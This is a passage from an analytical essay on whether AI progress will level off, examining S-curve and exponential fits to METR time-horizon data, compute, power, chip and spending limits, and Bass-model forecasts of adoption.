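Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and δ₁ is the growth rate. The inflection point is the date d at which δ₁·d + δ₂ equals zero, which was 6 June 2025 in their fit. METR's original paper mentioned the same type of curve but put its inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation. In their view, the basic ability of language models grew quickly and then began to level off, because making models bigger had become too expensive. Reasoning then arrived as a second technology and kept overall growth going. They wrote this as

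h = γ₁·B(d)·[1 + γ₂·R(d)]

where B is basic ability and R is the quality of a model's reasoning, which is zero for models that do not reason. Both follow S-curves. The fit put the inflection point of B at 21 November 2024 and that of R at 6 June 2026. This combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

The paper includes a proof that multiplying S-curves together can produce a curve that looks exponential. Suppose three technologies reach their inflection points at regular intervals. On a logarithmic scale, the overall growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that have not yet reached their inflection points, so it falls from three units to two, then one, then zero when no technology is still in its early phase.

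In this simplified version, all the technologies grow from the start, so overall growth can only slow down. METR's data, however, sped up around the time that reasoning models arrived. The fitted model can reproduce a speed-up because, in it, reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning model appears. Another new technology could therefore cause another speed-up, and nothing in the growth data shows whether one is coming. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field.

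They compared five curves by the average squared difference between the fitted and measured time horizons.

| Curve | Average squared error (minutes²) |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 |
| Basic ability and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

The single S-curve has by far the smallest error, typically about five minutes, but Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair. They chose the single S-curve's parameters to minimise this error, whereas METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the time horizon, and the three combined curves were fitted to the AI systems' individual successes and failures. The combined curves also have more parameters than METR's, and every curve was tested only on the data used to fit it.

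The authors acknowledge that multiplying the two abilities is also an untested assumption. They present their work as a plausible alternative and a sign of how fragile exponential forecasts are, but they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

### What the next models did

Models released after the paper make it possible to test its single S-curve. The paper does not give the curve's ceiling, but the inflection point limits how high the ceiling can be. The curve was at half its ceiling in June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out with a time horizon of 137 minutes. Given the average error in the table, the curve can miss any one model by at most 20 minutes, so it was at most 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out. It was lower in June, so half the ceiling must be less than 157 minutes, and the whole ceiling less than about 5.2 hours.

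METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Even the lower bound is slightly above the highest possible ceiling. By November, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, roughly eight times that ceiling. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which can shift all the estimates up or down, but probably not by a factor of eight.

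The combined curve lasted longer, though it also seems to have been too low. In June 2026 its reasoning part was at half its ceiling and its basic part was past half, so their product could not quite quadruple from there. If GPT-5's result is extended at one doubling every 196 days, METR's exponential would have been at about seven hours by then. That would put the combined curve's ceiling below 30 hours, less than a 40-hour working week.

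The exponential with a seven-month doubling time also forecast badly. Extended the same way from GPT-5, it reaches only 12 hours by November 2026. Noticing the faster trend and extending it would have given the best forecast.

Sandberg and colleagues found that early S-curve fits tend to put the inflection point at about the present. Ge and colleagues' result also fits this pattern, since their estimated inflection point fell five months before the last model in the data. Their fit was poor evidence that AI capability was about to level off, though it may still level off eventually.

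### Minutes or logarithms

Much of the disagreement between METR and Ge and colleagues came from how they measured a curve's errors. Suppose a curve predicts a time horizon of 40 minutes for a model whose measured horizon is 4 minutes. The prediction is wrong by a factor of ten, and its squared error is 36² = 1,296. For another model, the curve predicts 360 minutes when the measured horizon is 300. This prediction is only 20% too high, but its squared error is 60² = 3,600, nearly three times as large.

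A curve fitted by minimising squared error in minutes can therefore be off by a factor of ten on an early model if that makes it slightly more accurate on a late one, so the first five years of data hardly affect the result. In effect, the single S-curve describes the models from late 2024 to late 2025, whose time horizons happened to rise in a nearly straight line when measured in minutes.

Fitting logarithms reverses the weighting. The tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or 11 when squared, and the 20% error is 0.26 doublings, or 0.07 when squared, so the tenfold error counts about 160 times as much. Castro and colleagues avoided the same problem by fitting the logarithms of the Spanish case counts.

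Logarithms are the better choice because METR's measurement errors grow roughly in proportion to the time horizon. Squared minutes would make sense if METR could be wrong by the same number of minutes for every model, but the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 60 hours wide, while GPT-4's entire time horizon was about 4 minutes.

If AI capability follows a logistic curve that reached its turning point on 6 June 2025, its proportional growth rate should have halved by then, making the doubling time twice as long as at the start. Greenblatt's estimates for 2024 and 2025 instead show the doubling time getting shorter.

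However, METR's own fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Its exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of time horizons. Those horizons grew from a few seconds to more than two hours over those years, about 12 doublings, so the remaining 2% still leaves a typical error of about half a doubling for each model. Two doublings before its inflection point, a logistic curve is only a third of a doubling below its exponential (see the earlier table of doublings). A bend of that size could easily be present without noticeably worsening the fit.

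### Four shapes, one history

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, avoided the choice between minutes and logarithms by analysing the individual attempts with item response theory, a method from educational testing. A student's percentage score depends on how hard the exam was, so statisticians estimate the students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. In the model, the chance of success depends on the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty, and difficulty rises with the time the task takes people.

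Moss then fitted four curves for how ability changes with release date. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. A quadratic curve bends upwards, so growth keeps speeding up. A power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve is an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four fit the data about equally well.

Their forecasts were very different. The table shows the average date, with a 95% interval, when each curve predicts AI will have a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person a month and on tasks that take 125 years.

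| Shape | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The first three shapes give dates that differ by ten months for one-month tasks and by two and a half years for 125-year tasks. The saturating curve almost never reaches either. Each interval covers only the uncertainty within one shape, not the uncertainty about which shape is right. Someone who gave the saturating curve a one-in-four chance would have to say that AI might never do one-month tasks, and the data give no basis for accepting or rejecting those odds. Moss writes that "Your priors rule here", meaning that the forecast depends mostly on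 what the forecaster believed beforehand.

If growth was exponential, the data put the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The power law could bend downwards, but its estimates pointed to acceleration. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start.

The main analysis used only METR's newer data set, which mostly covers models since 2024. Someone from METR replied that an exponential or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit best over the whole period since 2019. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none followed the kink around the start of the newer data.

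A second dispute concerned 80% reliability. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate by more than the easy ones raise it. Accounting for this, Moss estimated that the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was under one minute, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR agreed with the principle but, using a similar model of their own, found 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. The results may differ because Moss treated estimates of how long tasks take humans as measurements, so errors in the estimates looked like differences in difficulty.

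The 80% figures cannot serve as a separate check on the trend, because METR (2026) derives the 50% and 80% time horizons from the same two-parameter curve. If a new model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes less steep, and the 80% time horizon can fall even though the model has not got worse at anything.

### What a tenfold gain is worth

A time horizon that grows from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same on a logarithmic chart as one that grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian showed that the first of these gains is much easier. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the human time:

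log₂[p / (1 − p)] = α − β·log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time and α is the AI system's ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that never falls:

log₂[p / (1 − p)] = α − β·f(log₂ t)

They fitted it to 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI. To check that the flat stretch was not an accident of the fit, they repeatedly hid a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. Both versions of their method beat METR's straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

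Because of the flat stretch, even if AI ability improved at a perfectly steady pace, the time horizon would rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and then slow down. An analyst could mistake this for a turning point. The reverse would happen at a steep stretch. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, so this problem affects the models of 2023 and 2024, the same period in which the trend changes pace.

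Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and the overall trend still seems to hold. They plotted their estimates of ability α directly, without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons.

They warn that difficulty might rise unusually slowly or quickly once tasks take people longer than about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the data they used. A time horizon of a working week is past that length. If the line on METR's chart bends there, an analyst will first have to find out whether the AI systems changed or only the relationship between human time and difficulty.

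### How much do the human times matter?

All these analyses treat the human times as exact, but many are rough. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's judgment. The problem is worst for long tasks. The statistician who replied to Moss thought only about 5 of the 30 longest had been timed.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation and included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons were much less certain. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

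The doubling time is more robust because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would change the date of any milestone by about four months at one doubling every 3.6 months.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend line. For instance, METR may have found faster people for its harder tasks. The human times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, and time horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not published the data needed.

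An error in the analysis can have a similar effect. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in its statistical method. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. A drop of 20% is also the gap between a logistic curve and the exponential it started on, two doublings before the inflection point. METR adds that its results are becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as AI systems solve more of its tasks.

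### Work inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) objects that the whole debate concerns the wrong tasks. He compares time horizons from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own work. He finds that the real-world time horizons are far shorter, and says that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts had implied.

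His comparison uses 80% reliability. For the same models, he calculates that benchmark scores imply time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data do and 41 times as long as Google's do. For the best models available on 1 September, the benchmarks imply 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal time horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

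METR's own explanations make it plausible that AI systems do much worse on real work than on its tests. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project, and success is often a matter of opinion. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges the same weakness in its own data on work that requires judgment.

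The exact ratios are less reliable. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. The conversion adds uncertainty to an 80% figure that was already in dispute.

Critics have raised this problem with Naam and have also pointed out that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Suppose that nobody can do 15% of them, perhaps because some information is missing. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an AI system must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Under METR's formula for the success rate, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), with β = 1, a system that succeeds on 80% of tasks of a given length succeeds on 94% of tasks a quarter as long. This fourfold difference would explain part of a 33-fold gap, though not most of it.

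Critics also object that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released comparable data, so outsiders cannot check this.

Slower growth would matter more for forecasting than a lower level. A time horizon that is always 33 times shorter reaches each milestone about five doublings later, which is 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. If practical ability also grows more slowly, the delay grows over time, and extending METR's line will give increasingly inaccurate forecasts of what AI can do at work.

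However, the evidence for slower growth covers only four months, barely more than one doubling time at METR's pace. Staff may also give AI harder work as it improves, in which case its success rate at a given task length would rise more slowly than its ability. METR's studies of other kinds of tasks found very different time horizons but similar exponential growth. Naam's data are therefore good evidence of a gap between tests and practical work, but weak evidence of how it is changing. They do not show a bend in METR's curve, because that curve measures performance on tests.

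### Tests with a maximum score

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions a system gets right, which cannot exceed 100%. Ge and colleagues note that METR introduced the time horizon partly because a score with an upper limit cannot show whether growth is exponential.

METR's formula can be used to calculate scores on such a test. If every task takes a person an hour and β is again 1, the score is h / (h + 1 hour), where h is the time horizon. In this example, h doubles every four months without slowing.

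| Month | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes | 11% |
| 4 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 33% |
| 12 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 16 | 2 hours | 67% |
| 20 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 24 | 8 hours | 89% |
| 28 | 16 hours | 94% |

The score follows a logistic curve exactly. It rises by 17 percentage points in the four months before month 12, by the same amount in the four months after, and by only 5 points in the last four. The time horizon doubles in every row, but a reader who saw only the last column might conclude that progress was running out.

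The bend disappears when the odds of success, p/(1 − p), are plotted on a logarithmic scale. The odds are 1 to 8 in the first row, 1 to 4 in the second and 1 to 2 in the third, and they double in every later row. Nguyen and Fithian use this scale for the same reason when they plot success rates for tasks of fixed lengths, though they admit that it is harder to read than hours and minutes.

A test score's turning point is also much easier to forecast than an epidemic's, because everyone knows the maximum score in advance. By month 4, an analyst who knew the doubling time could have predicted that the score would reach its inflection point in month 12. That date depends only on when the time horizon reaches the length of the tasks. If the test had used four-hour tasks, the same AI systems would have reached the inflection point eight months later.

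## Can limits on computing power date a slowdown in advance?

Computing power has no known maximum, unlike a test score, but its growth requires electricity, chips and money. Forecasters can measure these, so they could work out when one will run short. Researchers tried this in 2018, and enough time has passed to check their forecasts.

### The compute trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 for the largest AI systems. It grew about 300,000-fold between AlexNet, which recognised images, and AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. OpenAI expected cost to limit growth eventually, but thought the trend could last several more years because the chips for the largest training runs cost only a few million dollars.

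Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, turned the cost limit into dates. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. By Carey's calculation, the cost of the largest experiment therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If T is that time, then

years left = T × log₁₀(spending cap / current cost)

Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million and the most a company could spend on one experiment at $20 billion, the size of Amazon's or Google's research budget. This limit is 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, or 3.3 tenfold increases, which gives roughly four years of growth. For the US government, Carey assumed a limit of $200 billion, about 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), the same share that the Manhattan Project cost at its peak.

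In 2022 Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in *AI and Compute*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They also considered chip supply, estimating that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year.

| Forecast | What runs out | Latest date for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, companies | $20 billion for one experiment | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey, US government | $200 billion for one experiment | mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
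| CSET, chips | every AI chip in every data centre, for three years | December 2025 |
| CSET, money | the whole of US GDP | June 2026 to May 2027 |

The dates are not very sensitive to the assumptions, because costs were rising so fast. If CSET had miscounted the chips by a factor of ten, its date would have moved by only a year.

All four dates were correct as upper limits, but the trend had ended years before any of them. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten. Growth stalled around the time OpenAI published its analysis, when costs were about 1/2,000 of Carey's cap for companies.

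One possible reason is that engineers found it hard to use more chips at once. OpenAI had credited the trend mainly to researchers repeatedly finding ways to do this, and CSET thought communication between chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Nobody had a formula for predicting when such a problem would stop growth.

The choice of systems may also have exaggerated the break. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or one doubling every five or six months. That is much slower than OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large run, which would have made its trend line steeper.

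CSET correctly expected compute growth to "slow rather than end abruptly". According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run known to Epoch, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 3,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a doubling every eight months. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, the run would have used more than 100 million times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

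CSET was less successful at predicting company spending. It described $2 billion as a very high price for training a model, though within a nation-state's budget. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That total covers far more than one training run, but it shows how quickly an assumed limit on spending can become outdated.

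### The slowdown in chip sales

Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth has since slowed to the 2.5-fold a year that You reports.

Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown may also reflect a dip in sales between two generations of chips. Nvidia recently began shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of July 2026. A forecaster who knows the product schedule has good reason to wait before calling this another trend break.

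No published forecast seems to have dated the slowdown after 2023 in advance. In a more recent forecast, from May 2026, Sevilla projected that the world's capacity to run a given AI model would grow 3.4-fold a year until 2032, in line with past growth in computing power. By November, Li put the latest yearly growth at 2.6-fold for computing power and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents. Sevilla's projection was too high for computing power and too low for running agents, although the two studies measured capacity differently. The 3.4-fold figure was probably an average that included the surge of 2023, which would have distorted the projection.

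Computing power and the capacity to run agents can diverge because running a model takes more than arithmetic. Chips also have to move data in and out of memory. In Sevilla's model, both happen at the same time, so the slower one determines how long the work takes:

time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast a model can process a user's request, but memory speed usually limits how fast it can write an answer, because it produces one token at a time and has to fetch data from memory for each. A new chip with much faster memory can therefore run agents much better even if its arithmetic is only slightly faster.

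The table shows how this can produce a trend break. Arithmetic capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, as in Li's estimate, and memory speed grows 4.1-fold, as in Sevilla's. I assume memory speed starts at half of what the processors could use.

| Year | Answers that arithmetic allows | Answers that memory allows | Actual capacity | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1-fold |
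| 2 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 13.5 | 3.3-fold |
| 3 | 35.2 | 68.9 | 35.2 | 2.6-fold |

Each input grows at a constant rate, but growth in actual capacity slows sharply once memory stops being the bottleneck. An analyst who tracked both inputs could forecast that the slowdown would come about 18 months after the start, which would not be possible from the capacity figures alone.

### Electric power

The same calculation works for any resource with a fixed limit:

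years left = ln(limit / current use) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The largest AI data centre had about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity in Epoch AI's 2026 figures. If the power of the largest site doubled every year, that growth could last about 26 months with a limit of 5 gigawatts per site, or 50 months with a limit of 20 gigawatts. Computing capacity can grow faster than power, because newer chips do more calculations per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months.

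*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which researchers from Epoch AI co-wrote, projected in 2025 that the leading system in 2030 would need about 9 gigawatts, contain two million chips and cost $200 billion. It assumed that power use would double every year, starting from a 300-megawatt system in March 2025. Growth has been slightly faster so far, since at that pace no site would have reached 1.1 gigawatts until early 2027.

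This projection extends a trend and does not show that anyone can supply the electricity. Local opposition could stop projects well before the grid reaches a physical limit, and Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) describes new political risks for American data centres. However, companies can spread their work over several sites, so a limit on one site does not necessarily limit the total.

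### Chip production

A shortage of one component can hold back chip production even when others are plentiful. Bogaart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit. The four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of both, but only 12% of the supply of advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic.

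These shares indicate how long AI companies can grow by taking supplies from other customers. For logic chips, they could grow about eightfold, which would take 2.3 years at 2.5-fold growth a year. For memory and packaging, they could grow by only a ninth, which would take about six weeks. After that, growth depends on new factories and better designs. Production kept growing in 2026, so a high share is a warning about the next bottleneck but does not give a date for a slowdown.

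Shortages can also appear when demand outgrows supply. Sevilla estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025. The range is wide because long requests take much more computation. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second and growing about tenfold a year.

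If supply grows 3.4-fold a year, these figures put the start of a shortage anywhere between 2025 and early 2030. The earliest date comes from the estimate that demand was already eight times supply, and the latest from the estimate that supply was 100 times demand, a gap that would take a little over four years to close. Sevilla considers a shortage likely soon, particularly for agents, which need long requests, but these estimates alone are not enough to confirm the date.

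A single company's computing power can also grow faster than the world's total for a time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. A company that started with 10% of the world's AI computing power and grew fourfold a year, while the total grew 2.6-fold, would own all of it after about five years, so its growth would have to slow before then. A slowdown in chip sales can therefore take years to affect the companies that train the most capable models.

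### Money

Spending is the clearest example of how a limit sets a latest date for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. The table shows how long that growth could last under four illustrative caps, counting from the middle of that quarter.

| Spending cap per year | Multiple of present spending | Time left | Latest date |
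|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 2.5 | 8 months | April 2027 |
| $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP | 7.5 | 17 months | January 2028 |
| $1 trillion | 25 | 28 months | December 2028 |
| $30 trillion, about all of US GDP | 750 | 57 months | May 2031 |

Even if a company could spend $1 trillion a year on compute, fourfold annual growth would have to end by December 2028. A cap ten times higher would delay that by only 20 months, so even a rough estimate of the cap helps date the slowdown.

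The table does not give the most likely date, because investors could lose confidence next year, or Anthropic's revenue could grow more slowly than its costs. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies could keep investing after that by borrowing, selling shares or using savings, so reaching that point would be a sign of financial strain rather than a fixed limit.

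Computing power would keep growing after spending reached a cap, because chips would keep getting cheaper. The cap would cause a trend break, after which a constant budget would buy 1.2 to 1.8 times as much computing power each year as the year before, at the rates Carey used.

### Data

A shortage of training data is the hardest limit to put a date on. A common rule for training language models is to increase the amount of data in proportion to the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, the need for data grows about 2.2-fold. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate of usable data would shift the predicted date of a shortage by almost three years.

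The supply of training data is also hard to define. Developers can reuse text, have AI systems write new examples, or train models on tasks that a computer can check. These methods could postpone a shortage for a long time, but nobody can count how much useful data they will produce. A forecast based on the amount of text on the internet gives the date when that text will run out, but AI progress may not slow then.

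### From computing power to capability

Even a correct forecast of computing power might not predict capability. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up around the start of 2024, just as growth in chip sales slowed. Anyone who had predicted the slowdown in chip sales and assumed that capability growth would slow too would have been wrong.

This has several possible explanations. Companies need time to install chips and train models on them, so the surge of 2023 may have helped later models. The leading companies also increased their share of the world's computing power. Reinforcement learning gave them a new way to improve models, and at first it used little of their training compute.

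That last explanation is the basis for the early-2026 forecast that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows fiftyfold a year while the total grows fivefold, its share reaches 10% after one year and 100% after two. Its growth must then fall to fivefold a year. If it starts at 0.1%, this takes three years. The mechanism is sound, but dating the slowdown requires knowing the starting share and the growth rates, which AI companies rarely publish.

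In one version of the forecast, the doubling time for time horizons returned to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate was still 3.6 months. Other tests show no slowdown either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record. Bogaart and colleagues note that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

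This evidence counts against an early slowdown, but the forecast period lasts until the end of 2027. A halved growth rate can take about 14 months to show in METR's data, so a slowdown that began in the autumn of 2026 might not be clear until late 2027. The forecast also allowed for AI speeding up progress by helping with research, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has been happening.

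### What slower compute growth would do

The effect of a compute slowdown depends on how much of AI progress comes from compute. The next table covers a hypothetical case in which growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, while progress from other sources continues at its old pace. When the slowdown begins, the time horizon is one working week and has been doubling every 3.6 months.

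| Share of progress that comes from compute | New doubling time | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| Half | 4.6 months | 9 months |
| All | 6.3 months | 13 months |

The middle row may be too optimistic. Researchers need compute for experiments, so a shortage would also slow their search for better algorithms. But if AI systems do more of the research, they could make up for some of the missing compute. In either case, even a sudden halving of compute growth might slow capability growth only modestly, which would be harder to detect than the halvings considered earlier.

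*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable, starting in January 2027. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this limit would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster, by about a year.

A simple calculation gives a similar delay. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research. Capping that share at 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, which the company would make up in just over a year if its compute grows fourfold a year. Such a cap lowers the amount of compute once and then lets it grow at the old rate, so it delays later milestones without necessarily changing growth permanently. The calculation leaves out any feedback from AI to research, which could make the delay longer or shorter.

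Resource estimates may be more useful for abilities AI does not yet have. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extending trends often works better for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but is little help with tasks it cannot do at all. For those tasks, he starts from the resources the human brain needed.

Erdil estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 operations to produce the brain's way of learning. AI developers had used perhaps 10^30 in total, at the high end of his range, and he expected that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the number of operations needed to find a method as good as the brain's is equally likely to fall in any tenfold step between 10^30 and 10^45, developers would cover three of the fifteen steps, which gives them a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the true probability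 is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse method with more compute.

The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10^35 operations, the same calculation would give a 60% chance before any allowance for errors. Counting chips more accurately would barely change either figure, because most of the uncertainty is about how much computing power the task requires.

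## Can the levelling-off of AI adoption be forecast?

Adoption is the only one of the three AI curves with a firm maximum. Marketing researchers have also spent decades fitting S-curves to the spread of new products, so such forecasts have a long track record.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass published his model of product adoption in 1969, for durable goods such as household appliances. If F is the share of eventual customers who already have the product, then

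dF/dt = (a + b·F)·(1 − F)

The last bracket is the share of people who have not adopted yet. Some of them adopt because of outside influences such as advertising, at rate a. Others imitate people who already have the product, at rate b·F, which rises as the product spreads. If a is zero, the equation becomes dF/dt = b·F·(1 − F), the logistic equation of a simple epidemic with imitation in place of infection.

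New adoption peaks at

t* = ln(b/a) / (a + b)

when slightly less than half of the eventual customers have adopted. If a is larger than b, there is no such peak and sales are highest at launch. With b = 0.38 per year, the peak comes 6.2 years after launch for a = 0.03 and 9.3 years after launch for a = 0.01.

The size of the market does not appear in this formula. But a forecaster sees numbers of customers, not shares of an unknown total, and so has to estimate the size of the market as well. If N people have adopted out of a market of m, then

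new customers per year = a·m + (b − a)·N − (b/m)·N²

While N is small, the last term hardly matters. Early sales therefore determine a·m and b − a, but not m itself. The table compares two invented products with the same a·m and b − a.

| Years since launch | Customers if m = 100,000 (a = 0.03, b = 0.38) | Customers if m = 300,000 (a = 0.01, b = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,580 | 3,590 |
| 2 | 8,510 | 8,630 |
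| 3 | 15,050 | 15,640 |
| 4 | 23,300 | 25,200 |
| 6 | 43,900 | 54,500 |
| 10 | 81,300 | 154,800 |
| Peak of new adoption | year 6.2 | year 9.7 |

After two years, the two markets' customer numbers differ by 1.5%, although one market is three times as large as the other and peaks three and a half years later.

### Fits made before the peak

In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found that when analysts fit the Bass model to an unfinished adoption curve, the estimated ceiling often lies close to the number of adopters in the latest data. For 12 real innovations, each 10% increase in the number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%. At that rate, the estimated ceiling grows by about 40% while the number of adopters doubles.

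The same drift appeared in simulated data that followed the Bass model, so a wrong choice of curve was not the only cause. In conditions typical of marketing, the fits could underestimate m and a by 20% and overestimate b by 30%. The bias was worse with noisier data, fewer data points and a curve further from its ceiling. In a test on six innovations, a more flexible model with extra parameters increased the drift.

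These errors partly cancel in the formula for the peak. If the true values are a = 0.03 and b = 0.38, the biased estimates put the peak at 5.8 years instead of 6.2. That is the effect of the average bias, though, and a single noisy fit can miss by much more. Van den Bulte and Lilien considered the problems large enough to make long-term forecasts from such models problematic. Some researchers who use the Bass model leave out any series that has not passed its peak, which is consistent with Debecker and Modis's rule that the data should cover at least half of the curve.

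### Solar and wind power

The mistaken solar forecasts mentioned earlier come from the *World Energy Outlook*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Astral Codex Ten describes a chart by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra that compares the forecasts in successive editions with actual installations. After each year of strong growth, the IEA forecast that installations would level off or even fall slightly, but they kept growing.

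The IEA's scenarios were partly conditional on governments not going far beyond their existing policies. Governments often did, so misjudging the technology explains only part of the error.

In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues tried to improve on such forecasts with PROLONG, a model that uses the histories of many countries. By 2023, solar power had begun sustained growth in 90 countries and onshore wind in 63. Many of these countries had passed their first inflection point, so their data provided evidence about later growth that the world total could not yet provide.

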